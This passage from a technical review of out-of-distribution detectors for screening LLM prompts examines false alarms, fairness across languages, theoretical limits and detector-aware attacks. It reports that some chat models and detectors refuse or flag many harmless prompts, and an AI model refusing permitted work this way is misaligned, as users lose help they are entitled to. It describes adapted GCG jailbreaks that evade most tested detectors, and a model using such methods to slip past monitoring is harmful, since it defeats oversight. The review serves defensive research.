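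T3's results on OR-Bench probably measure the share of harmful prompts that pass when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones, as in the paper's other tests, rather than these false alarms. Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 22.2% for the Gaussian mixture version and 25.2% for the one-class SVM, compared with 14.8% for LlamaGuard 3-1B. These figures equal 133, 151 and 89 of the 600 toxic prompts in the test, and the first two can't be shares of its 1,500 safe prompts.

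The F1 scores are consistent with this reading. Several older OOD methods score exactly 0.8333, which a detector would get by accepting every prompt if safe prompts were the positive class. So at a false positive rate of 5%, T3 missed 22% to 25% of the toxic prompts and LlamaGuard missed 15%. These figures don't support the paper's claim that T3 reduces over-refusal by 75% compared with older methods.

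T3 also had an advantage in this test because its reference set was 3,500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench itself, which gave it many examples of alarming but acceptable requests. Operators who can collect such examples may get similar results, but those who use only general instructions may not.

Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms more directly when they tested MTK. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts from Dolly, then applied that threshold to 500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. They used GCG jailbreaks as the attacks.

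| Detector | What it examines | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Neighbours at each layer | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| SaP | Safe region of hidden states | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered prompts | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to refusal | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| GradCuff | Gradients | 90% | 5% | 12% |
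| HSF | Classifier on hidden states | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| SelfDefend | Another model's judgement | 99% | 4% | 55% |

SelfDefend caught the most jailbreaks but flagged more than half of the 500 harmless OR-Bench prompts. MTK flagged only about ten of them, a lower rate than on ordinary prompts. However, a quarter of the benign prompts in MTK's bank came from OR-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues gave the other seven detectors OR-Bench examples too. All seven then raised fewer false alarms, but six also caught fewer jailbreaks. SaP's detection rate, for example, fell from 73% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that MTK's advantage comes from its method and not from the extra data. Testing MTK on the same prompts with no OR-Bench examples in its bank would check this more directly, but their comparison doesn't include that test.

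Results were similar for models that accept images. Of the harmless image-text pairs that looked alarming, MTK flagged 1.4% when protecting one model and 7.3% when protecting another, while JailDAM flagged 27% and 21%. MTK's bank again included examples from the same collection as the test.

### Who receives the false alarms

A service can meet its overall target for false alarms and still treat a small group badly. Suppose 98% of harmless queries are in English, and the detector flags 0.5% of those but 25.5% of the 2% in other languages. The overall false positive rate meets a target of 1%, but people who write in other languages receive just over half of the false alarms.

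Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, explain why outlier detectors tend to flag minorities disproportionately. The detectors look for rare examples because rarity may indicate risk, and members of a minority are rare by definition. In a simulation with two groups, shrinking one group relative to the other raised its outlier scores and the share of its members that the detector flagged. If staff can review only a fixed number of flags, reviewing more people from the minority also leaves fewer reviews for everyone else.

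*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) suggests that, besides rarity, features that vary widely within a group can cause false alarms, even if they have nothing to do with the task. The paper looked at detectors that compress pictures of faces and flag those they compress badly. Many of the outliers were African Americans, who made up less than 15% of the dataset. People in some groups with many outliers wore many different styles of hat. Inconsistent spelling or a mixture of languages might have a similar effect on text detectors, though the face experiments did not test this.

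Programmers are at risk of having harmless queries flagged, because code tends to have high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that a single perplexity threshold may not suit every subject. There is less evidence about other specialists, because T3's tests on human resources and computer code included no harmless questions from those fields.

### Users of less common languages

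T3's one-class SVM had almost the same AUROC in all 14 languages of RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.83 in Russian to 0.99 in French. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that operators don't need to calibrate T3 separately for each language.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it did not measure false alarms in each language. It compared up to 800 harmful prompts in each language with a single pool of safe prompts from OpenAssistant. A detector that flagged all Japanese text, harmful or not, could have done just as well on the Japanese part of the test. A simple way to measure false alarms would be to collect harmless prompts in all 14 languages and count how many T3 flags in each at one threshold.

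The paper's claim that T3 learned only from English is also uncertain. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote in many languages, and the description of the reference set does not mention removing the non-English text.

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) measured false alarms by language, but for a detector that flags prompts whose embeddings are close to those of known unsafe English prompts, rather than far from those of normal ones. Using a quarter of its unsafe examples, the detector flagged 63% of harmless prompts in English and 16% in one machine translation into Arabic. The share of unsafe prompts it caught also fell, from 95% in English to 52% in the Arabic translation.

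Translation apparently moved both harmful and harmless prompts away from the English examples, even though the embeddings were multilingual. An OOD detector with an English reference set flags prompts far from its examples, so this shift would cause more false alarms in Arabic. The size of the effect probably depends on the prompts. On well-known jailbreak templates, the unsafe examples worked almost equally well across languages, with an AUROC of up to 0.993.

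Detectors that use hidden states may also need different thresholds for different languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that a model's hidden states still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in languages with little training data. But the harmfulness scores in those languages shift and tend to be smaller, so a threshold chosen in English could miss harmful prompts.

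Studies of chat models and harm classifiers suggest that the errors don't simply increase as a language gets rarer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that a Llama model refused 25.0% of harmless prompts in Amharic but 4.7% in Armenian. An Olmo model refused 6.5% in Amharic and 47.9% in Czech. Multilingual safety training reduced the Llama model's rate to zero in Amharic and Armenian.

*AfriGuard* (2026) found that specialised safety classifiers both refused too much and missed harm in African languages. In *TukaBench* (2026), chat models often refused close to half of harmless prompts. The clearer difference from English was that the models gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in African languages. None of these systems is an OOD detector, but their results are a good reason to measure each language instead of assuming one threshold will suit them all.

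An operator can identify each query's language and use harmless queries in that language to set its threshold, so that every language has the same false positive rate. Shekhar and colleagues warn that equal rates aren't enough, because a detector could find real outliers in one group and flag members of another at random. Flagging the highest-scoring 1% in each language at least follows the detector's ranking within that language. But if the ranking is poor in Amharic, the service will refuse 1% of harmless Amharic queries for little benefit, and attackers can translate their requests into Amharic to avoid detection.

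Retraining on unchecked flags could also lead the harm classifier to treat a minority's way of writing as a sign of harm. Shekhar and colleagues describe the same feedback loop in policing, where officers find more offences in the groups they watch most closely.

### When usage changes

A reference set describes the traffic at the time the operator collected it. People later find new uses for a model, developers add features, and an event in the news can bring thousands of questions on a subject few people had asked about. The detector will treat the resulting queries as unusual until the operator updates it.

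Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless queries overall but 60% of those from a new use, such as pasting in long error logs. When this use makes up 0.1% of harmless queries, it hardly affects the overall rate. If it grows to 5% and nothing else changes, the overall false positive rate rises to about 3.9%. A service with a million harmless queries a day would go from 10,000 false alarms a day to about 39,000.

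The OR-Bench experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how large such a change can be. They kept each threshold fixed and replaced ordinary harmless prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming, which raised SelfDefend's false positive rate from 4% to 55% and HSF's from 5% to 32%. They swapped the whole test set at once, whereas real traffic would usually change more gradually and less completely.

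Raising the threshold would bring the false positive rate back to 1% but let more attacks through. The operator could instead add the new use to the reference set. This deals with the cause, but it makes the scores less informative about attacks of a similar form. In the earlier example with three types of query, the rare type was 70 times as common among attacks as in safe traffic. If its share of safe traffic grew from 1% to 5%, that ratio would fall to 14.

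The operator can track the share of traffic that the detector flags each day. A sudden rise could come from a new harmless use or from an organised attack. The OOD score can't distinguish them, so someone has to look at a sample of the flagged queries.

### The limit set by overlap

Better reference sets and thresholds can't help if harmful and safe queries are too similar. Let A be the set of queries that a detector flags. Its true positive rate is the share of harmful queries in A, and its false positive rate is the share of safe queries in A, so

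TPR − FPR = Σ_{x in A} ( p_harm(x) − p_safe(x) )

This sum is largest if A contains every query that is more common among harmful queries than among safe ones, and no others. Both distributions add up to one, so the positive differences between them must equal the negative differences in total size. The positive ones therefore account for half of the sum of all absolute differences:

TPR − FPR ≤ ½ Σₓ | p_harm(x) − p_safe(x) | = TV

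The right-hand side is the total variation distance, or TV, between harmful and safe queries. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the example with three types of query, the differences are −0.70, 0.01 and 0.69, so TV is 0.70. Flagging both the uncommon and the rare types reaches this limit, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

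A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of harmful and harmless queries. If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of harmful queries. The same bound limits the AUROC to at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 in this case. These limits apply to any OOD detector, harm classifier or person that sees only the query.

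Some overlap between harmful and harmless queries is unavoidable when harm depends on the sender's purpose. A locksmith and a burglar can ask an identical question about opening a lock. An attacker can also split a harmful goal into innocuous queries, and scoring each query separately can't reveal that goal. More information, such as the account's history or the model's answer, can help separate harmful cases from safe ones.

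Converting a query into an embedding or a single score can't increase the distance between the distributions of harmful and harmless queries, but may reduce it a lot. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on jailbreaks in fluent language. The filter flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The text of those prompts may well have contained enough evidence of harm for a good classifier to catch them, but their perplexity didn't.

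The limit also affects how to read benchmark results. If a detector catches 95% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, the total variation distance (TV) between the harmful and safe test prompts is at least 0.9. If the two sets came from different collections, harmful and safe queries to a real service may be much closer together than the test prompts.

### Learning from safe queries alone

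Calculating TV requires both distributions, but an operator with only safe queries knows just one of them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when a large enough sample can make up for this. They call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the best achievable error for every pair of distributions in a given range as its sample of in-distribution examples grows.

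If the range includes every possible pair, OOD detection is not learnable. The main obstacle is overlap between safe queries and attacks. Suppose one type of query makes up 10% of safe traffic and 50% of attacks. Accepting this type causes fewer errors than flagging it if one query in a thousand is an attack, but more errors if half of all queries are attacks. A sample of safe queries is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from it which rule to use.

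AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. If one kind of attack mostly uses one type of query and another kind mostly uses a second type, the best ranking for detecting one attack is wrong for the other.

Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable when the algorithm chooses from a class of rules with limited complexity, a limit that normally makes supervised learning possible. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet this condition, but this helps little in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

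Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection becomes learnable if every harmful input is more than some fixed distance τ from every safe one. They also confirm that a lack of overlap between safe and harmful inputs is not sufficient in general, because a finite sample of safe examples leaves gaps, and any gap might contain either kind of input.

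The algorithm for this case accepts a new input only if it lies within τ of a safe example. It never accepts a harmful input, and its false alarms become rarer as the set of safe examples grows. The algorithm is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector, so its guarantees give some theoretical support to methods that measure distance to known safe queries.

The number of examples needed could still be a problem. In the worst case, covering a region twice as wide as τ takes roughly 2ᵈ examples in d dimensions, or about 1,000 for ten dimensions and 10³⁰¹ for a thousand. Embeddings of real text vary much less freely than the worst case assumes, so the number needed in practice should be far smaller. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst case lacks.

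Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one OOD detector to work everywhere. An operator needs to know whether harmful queries to their service are far from safe ones in the representation the detector uses.

### A failure and a success for T3

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on two collections in which harmful text might resemble safe text. The first was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. They used the chosen responses as the reference set and tried to detect the rejected ones. T3 had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, and none of the older OOD methods or existing safety tools did significantly better.

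They blame the reference set. The chosen responses contain a lot of toxic content, including lists of profanities, and the chosen and rejected responses in a pair may differ by only a word or two. The cosine similarity between their embeddings was above 0.95, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

This explanation is plausible, but the labels probably also contributed to the result. "Chosen" means that someone preferred the response to the alternative, not that it was safe, and a rejected response might just be less helpful. A harm detector shouldn't be expected to recover that distinction, so the result is weak evidence about T3's ability to separate harmful requests from safe ones. It does show that an operator can't rely on a collection's labels to guarantee a clean reference set.

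The second test used HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful commands as questions a student might ask. The writer might claim to be studying chemistry, then ask for an explanation of a reaction. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on these prompts, even though they seem likely to pass as ordinary. At a threshold that accepted 95% of safe prompts, it appears to have missed only two of the 46 HILL prompts. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the harmful purpose still produces unusual patterns in the wording.

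T3 may instead have detected the study-question format. Its reference set was 1,250 prompts from Dolly, and the safe test prompts were 250 others. The test included no harmless study questions, so a detector that flagged every study question would have done just as well. The test also had only 46 attacks, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, at roughly 85% to 99%.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. The harmful and safe examples in the HH-RLHF test came from the same source and were often nearly identical, while those in the HILL test came from different sources and had different styles. Neither experiment separates the effect of harm from the effect of style, which would require comparing HILL prompts with real students' questions on the same subjects.

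The choice of reference set could decide which result an operator gets. Suppose a fifth of the harmless queries to a tutoring service are study questions. With Dolly as the reference set, T3 might catch nearly all HILL prompts but also flag many of those questions. If the operator adds real study questions to the reference set, false alarms should fall, but HILL prompts will also look more normal. The detector then has to recognise a dangerous subject in a familiar format, and how well it does so depends on how clearly its embeddings separate the subjects.

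Out-of-distribution detection is easier when a service covers a narrow subject. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the reference set and tried to detect questions about philosophy, literature or cooking, nearly all methods did extremely well, including the older ones that had failed on harmful requests. An operator could use such a detector to keep a mathematics tutor on its subject. The detector would block both a request for malware and a request for a recipe, without having to classify either as harmful or harmless.

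For general services, Ganguly and colleagues propose using T3 to find clearly unusual queries and a slower model that reasons about intent for cases near the boundary. This could reduce false alarms on unusual but harmless queries. But to help catch harmful queries that look ordinary, the operator would also have to send the slower model some of the queries with low OOD scores, which make up most of the traffic.

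## Inputs crafted to look normal to the detector

Most of the attacks described so far were not designed to get past an OOD detector. A detector-aware attack is harder to catch because the attacker knows how the detector works and crafts the input to look normal to it. Researchers have studied these attacks most closely for images, where they can state exactly how much an attacker may change an input.

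### Small changes to images

The usual limit, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 1/255, each colour value can move by one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Nobody would notice the difference, so a detector should treat the changed image like the original.

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes two errors that crafted changes to an image can cause in a program that reads traffic signs for a car. The detector may accept a picture of a mailbox, which the program then reads as a stop sign. It may also reject a real stop sign, so the car doesn't respond to it. For a chatbot, wrongly rejecting an ordinary input matters mainly when a query includes someone else's text, such as a web page.

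Chen and colleagues combine both errors in one measure:

error = ½ · [ share of ordinary x for which some x + δ is flagged + share of unusual x for which some x + δ is accepted ]

Here δ is any change within the limit ε, so a single successful change counts as an error. Nobody can try every possible change, so testers search for harmful ones. A failed search doesn't prove that none exist.

The table shows results for a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories, averaged over six collections of unusual images. The threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images. For the "after" columns, the researchers altered both ordinary and unusual images by at most 1/255.

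| Detector | Unusual images accepted, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Outlier exposure | 4% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| ALOE | 5% | 54% | 0.98 | 0.91 |

ALOE is Chen and colleagues' own method. The other three methods did worse than chance on the altered images. Maximum softmax probability scored an altered unusual image as more normal than an altered ordinary one about nine times out of ten.

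The detector for traffic signs was easier to protect. With outlier exposure, it accepted 26% of altered unusual images and still had an AUROC of 0.96. Signs resemble one another and little else, which probably makes unusual images easier to distinguish from ordinary ones.

### Attacks on the classifier

Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish attacks on the detector from attacks on the classifier it protects. A detector may miss an adversarial example that makes a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, even if the example wasn't designed to evade the detector. In Chen and colleagues' tests, detectors set to flag 5% of ordinary photographs flagged only 4% to 13% of such images. Chen and colleagues argue that detectors are right not to flag such an image, because it still shows a cat and so belongs to the ordinary data, but an operator who hoped to catch attacks would see this as a failure.

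Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test of this kind in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They studied 16 detectors that developers can add to a trained classifier without retraining it, and judged all 16 inadequate. In one test on ImageNet photographs, twelve had an AUROC below 0.06. The attack had probably made the classifier very confident in its wrong answers, and these detectors treated high confidence as a sign of a normal image.

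Mahalanobis distance did far better in that test, with an AUROC above 0.99, and a variant of it scored 0.95. Against another attack, which makes smaller changes, they scored only 0.49 and 0.65, respectively. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that Mahalanobis distance would do much worse against one that was.

### Training on altered images

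ALOE is a form of outlier exposure that trains on the worst altered version of each image that it can find:

minimise over f: mean over training examples (x, y) of max_δ L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · mean over outliers x′ of max_δ L(f(x′ + δ), U)

As before, L measures the error of a prediction, U gives every class the same probability, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. Each training step searches for the changes that cause the largest errors, then adjusts the classifier to reduce those errors.

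ALOE depends heavily on altering the outliers as well as the ordinary images. A version that altered only the ordinary images accepted 89% of unusual images under attack, compared with 54% for the full method. ALOE also performed poorly on a harder task, scoring 0.61 under attack when the classifier had 100 categories.

In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) later tested ALOE and other detectors with changes of up to 8/255. They also made the task harder by using unusual images similar in style to the ordinary ones. The table gives the AUROC for the ten-category classifier.

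| Detector | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| DHM | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| ATOM | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| ALOE | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| RODEO | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| AROS | 0.88 | 0.80 |

DHM was not designed to resist attacks, whereas the other four were. AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis's own method, treats an image's features as a state z that changes over time according to

dz/dt = h(z)

AROS learns the function h through training that encourages ordinary images and outliers to settle at different resting points. A resting point is stable if a state pushed slightly away from it stays nearby. AROS aims for a stronger form of stability, in which the state also returns to the resting point. For example, if h(z) = −z, the resting point is 0, and a push of 0.1 shrinks to less than 0.001 after five units of time. The effect of a small change to an image is meant to fade in the same way. AROS needs no real outliers,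 because it creates artificial ones from combinations of features that are rare in ordinary images.

Stability helps only if an image's features start close to the right resting point, and a tiny change to the image can move them far away. AROS therefore begins with an image encoder trained on altered images. Without that training, AROS's AUROC under attack fell from 0.80 to 0.57. Replacing the stability objective with ordinary classification training reduced the AUROC to 0.18.

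Across 15 pairs of image collections, AROS had a mean AUROC of 0.74 under attack, compared with 0.44 for RODEO. On unaltered images, AROS scored 0.82, well below DHM's 0.93. AROS would still make many errors under attack in practice. For the ten-category classifier, it misjudged 45% of one group when its threshold was set to judge 95% of the other correctly.

Mirzaei and Mathis ran these tests themselves, so others need to confirm AROS's lead. ALOE's AUROC was 0.91 in its developers' tests but 0.16 in Mirzaei and Mathis's, which shows how much the score depends on the size of the change and the choice of images.

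### Proven limits on confidence

A better attack can overturn any robustness result that comes from searching for harmful changes. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defences with better attacks in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Certified detection avoids this problem by proving a limit on the detector's score that holds for every change within ε.

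*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD, a method that flags images on which the classifier has low confidence. GOOD also proves a limit on how high that confidence could rise if someone altered an unusual image. It calculates this limit by replacing each pixel value with the range of values it could take, then working out the resulting ranges through every layer of the network.

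Suppose one unit of the network computes 2a − 3b, where a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and each can change by up to ε = 0.01. Its normal output is 0.40. The lowest possible output is 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = 0.35, and the highest is 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.45. The next layer uses this range as its input. The final ranges include every possible output, but they can be much too wide because the method lets each unit take its worst value regardless of the others.

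At the last layer, the method finds u_kl, the most by which the raw score of class k could exceed that of class l. The confidence can then be no higher than

maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−u_kl)

If no class's logit exceeds another's by more than 1, a ten-class classifier's confidence can be at most 1 / (1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. The lowest possible confidence is 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues used GOOD to prove that, for a chimpanzee photograph belonging to none of the classifier's ten classes, no change of up to 0.01 per pixel could raise the confidence to 22.7%.

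GOOD trains the classifier to lower these limits on a large collection of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues then calculate a guaranteed AUROC by assigning every unusual image its highest possible confidence and leaving the ordinary images unaltered. For a classifier of house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 0.97 on all four collections of unusual images, with no loss of accuracy. For a classifier of handwritten digits, it was only 0.03 on handwritten letters, although GOOD separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUROC of 0.99.

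Photographs were also difficult. In the test with similar unusual images, the version of GOOD that Bitterwolf and colleagues considered the best compromise had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.42. This is too low to prove that it beats chance, but much better than the 0.11 that outlier exposure scored under an actual attack. The version with the strongest guarantee reached 0.54, but its AUROC on unaltered images was 0.70, compared with 0.92 for outlier exposure.

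GOOD's limits are useful only for fairly shallow networks, which restricts the accuracy of the classifier. Meinke and colleagues' method, ProoD, avoids this restriction by using two networks. One is a certified discriminator, which estimates the probability p(in | x) that an image x is ordinary. The other is a classifier of any design. With K classes, ProoD combines them as

p(y | x) = p(in | x) · p(y | x, in) + (1 − p(in | x)) / K

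where p(y | x, in) is the classifier's probability for class y. If the discriminator's estimate can't exceed q anywhere within ε of an unusual image, the confidence can't exceed

q · (K − 1) / K + 1 / K

For q = 0.2 and ten classes, the limit is 28%, even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain of a wrong answer.

Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy or in the detection of unaltered images, but the limit depends on how common the discriminator's training assumes unusual images to be. The training assumes that half of all images are unusual, which keeps the discriminator's estimates low. If the developer instead assumes that ordinary images are 7.4 times as common as unusual ones, q rises from 0.2 to 0.65 and the limit from 28% to 68%. ProoD also does not guarantee that altered ordinary images will be accepted. Meinke and colleagues deliberately omitted this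 guarantee because robustness on ordinary images tends to reduce accuracy.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) offers guarantees for any network design without additional training. The guarantees apply when the total size of the change to an input is limited, rather than the change to each pixel. On average, the method's detection results were about 13% better than earlier approaches for a ten-category classifier and 5% better for a 100-category one.

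### Changes beyond the limit

These guarantees don't cover changes larger than ε. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors on larger changes that still look natural. The ordinary images were photographs in ten categories, and the unusual ones were house numbers. The table gives the AUROC for each type of change, measured on the most difficult images the researchers found.

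| Detector | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Moved or stretched | Recoloured | Computer-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| ATOM | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Outlier exposure | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| CSI | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

ATOM resisted small changes almost perfectly but did poorly on computer-generated house numbers. CSI, which combines several measures of unfamiliarity, was weak against small changes but strong against the generated house numbers. When the unusual images were computer-generated faces, however, its AUROC was only 0.48.

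In these tests, the attacker could see the detector's scores but not its internal workings. Keeping a detector's design secret may therefore give little protection if the service reveals the scores. Revealing only whether the service accepted a query gives an attacker less information.

ATOM's AUROC of 0.99 on small changes also contrasts with the 0.05 that Mirzaei and Mathis measured on the same two image collections. The two figures are hard to compare because Mirzaei and Mathis gave the attacker full access to the detector and altered the ordinary images too. The two versions of ATOM may also have differed, since their results on unaltered images were not the same.

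### Why detection isn't an easy way out

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it is to flag an altered image than to classify it correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the image shows. If a classifier with a detector is robust to changes of size ε, someone could use it to build a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2 and never rejects anything.

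In this proof, the original system is robust on an image x if it classifies x correctly and either flags or correctly classifies every version within ε. The new classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x. It works as follows:

1. If the original system accepts x̂, use its answer.
2. If the system flags x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that it accepts, and use the answer for that image.

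The search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Any other image x′ that the search finds is also safe to use, because

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The original system either flags or correctly classifies every input within ε of x, so if it accepts x′, its answer must be correct. The search could take an impractical amount of computing time, but it needs no additional training data.

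This gives a way to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Suppose a detector's developers report 90% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 on small photographs. Their result implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, but the best known classifier trained without extra data achieved about 79%. Either the developers have made a breakthrough in classification, or they haven't tested the detector against a strong enough attack.

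Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best available. The results for a Mahalanobis detector, for example, implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% at a distance where the best classifier had 59%. Most developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and later researchers broke many of the detectors. Certified results fit the theory much better. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at twice that distance.

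The result doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, because slow classifiers might be more robust than fast ones. It also covers only altered versions of inputs that have a correct class. A mailbox altered to pass as a traffic sign has no correct class, so the result doesn't limit how well a detector could catch it.

In query screening, the closest equivalent is a harm classifier paired with an OOD detector, which together label each query harmless, harmful or unusual. If this system handled every version of a query within ten edits, a slower harm classifier could handle every version within five without the "unusual" label. This assumes that ten edits never change whether a query is harmful.

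### Why text has no agreed limit

For images, ε is useful because a small enough change to the pixels doesn't alter what the picture shows. For text, the number of edits is not a reliable measure of how much the meaning has changed. Changing one letter turns a question about pest control, "How do I poison a rat?", into one about harming a pet, "How do I poison a cat?" Translating a request changes almost every character but leaves its meaning much the same.

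The distance between two embeddings is closer to a difference in meaning, but it depends on the encoder. If an encoder places a harmful request near a harmless one, a guarantee about everything within a fixed distance would cover both. Developers using different encoders also couldn't compare their distances.

An attacker has little reason to keep changes to a prompt small, because a chatbot's operator has no original to compare the finished prompt with. Researchers testing language models therefore can't report robustness to changes of a standard size. They have to specify the attack, what the attacker knows and how many harmless prompts the detector flags.

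### Detector-aware tests on language models

Zhang and colleagues tested five detectors this way, including their own, MTK, which uses a prompt's neighbours at each layer of the protected model. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model and the detector. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector caught. The ordinary attack is GCG, and the detector-aware attacks are versions of GCG adapted to each detector.

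| Detector | Ordinary attack, Llama 2 | Detector-aware attack, Llama 2 | Detector-aware attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The four other detectors missed every attack on Vicuna and most of those on Llama 2. The attacks still worked as jailbreaks, with success rates between 57% and 92% against these detectors. MTK's detection rate fell much less.

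These results provide little evidence about OOD detection in general, because Zhang and colleagues list the other four detectors as needing jailbreak examples. LoD and JailDAM, which learn the normal pattern of scores from safe inputs, were not among the detectors tested against a detector-aware attack. MTK was the only detector tested that fits its final stage to benign prompts alone, and even MTK needs malicious prompts for comparison.

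Zhang and colleagues also estimate how often an attack would both jailbreak the model and escape detection. For MTK on Llama 2, the attack succeeded 72% of the time and MTK missed 24% of the prompts, so they multiply these rates to get 17%. Multiplying them is correct only if success and detection are independent. If every missed prompt was a successful jailbreak, the true figure would be 24%.

The assumption matters more in some of Zhang and colleagues' other tests. They tried 27 versions of the attack on MTK with Llama 2, and MTK caught between 29% and 100% of the prompts. In one version, the attack succeeded 38% of the time and MTK missed 48% of the prompts. They report a combined rate of 18%, but the actual rate could be as high as 38%. Counting the successful jailbreaks that MTK missed would give the actual rate.

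MTK's average detection rate across the 27 versions was 85%, but this average is too favourable because it includes seven versions that an attacker would not use. MTK caught every prompt in those seven, but they jailbroke the model at most 5% of the time. They do show that avoiding detection can make a jailbreak less effective, so a detector can be useful even if some attacks get through.

A larger concern is that Zhang and colleagues designed the attacks on their own method. MTK's ranks change in jumps, which makes gradual improvements hard for an attacker to find, so the attacks had to target an approximation of its score. MTK may be difficult to evade, or these attacks may have been too weak. Bitterwolf and colleagues faced the same uncertainty with images, because detectors could easily look robust when the search for harmful changes got stuck. They had to combine several attacks to get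 more reliable results. Attacks on MTK by independent researchers would be stronger evidence, especially if they didn't all start from GCG.

The results for T3 and AdaptiveGuard described earlier come from existing harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which nobody had adapted to those detectors. They don't show how well either detector would do against an attacker who had studied it, and AdaptiveGuard might catch a smaller share of such attacks than the roughly 95% it caught of existing ones. AdaptiveGuard scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance, the measure whose AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.33 after tiny changes to photographs. An attacker can't change text by such tiny amounts, so the effect on AdaptiveGuard could be smaller.
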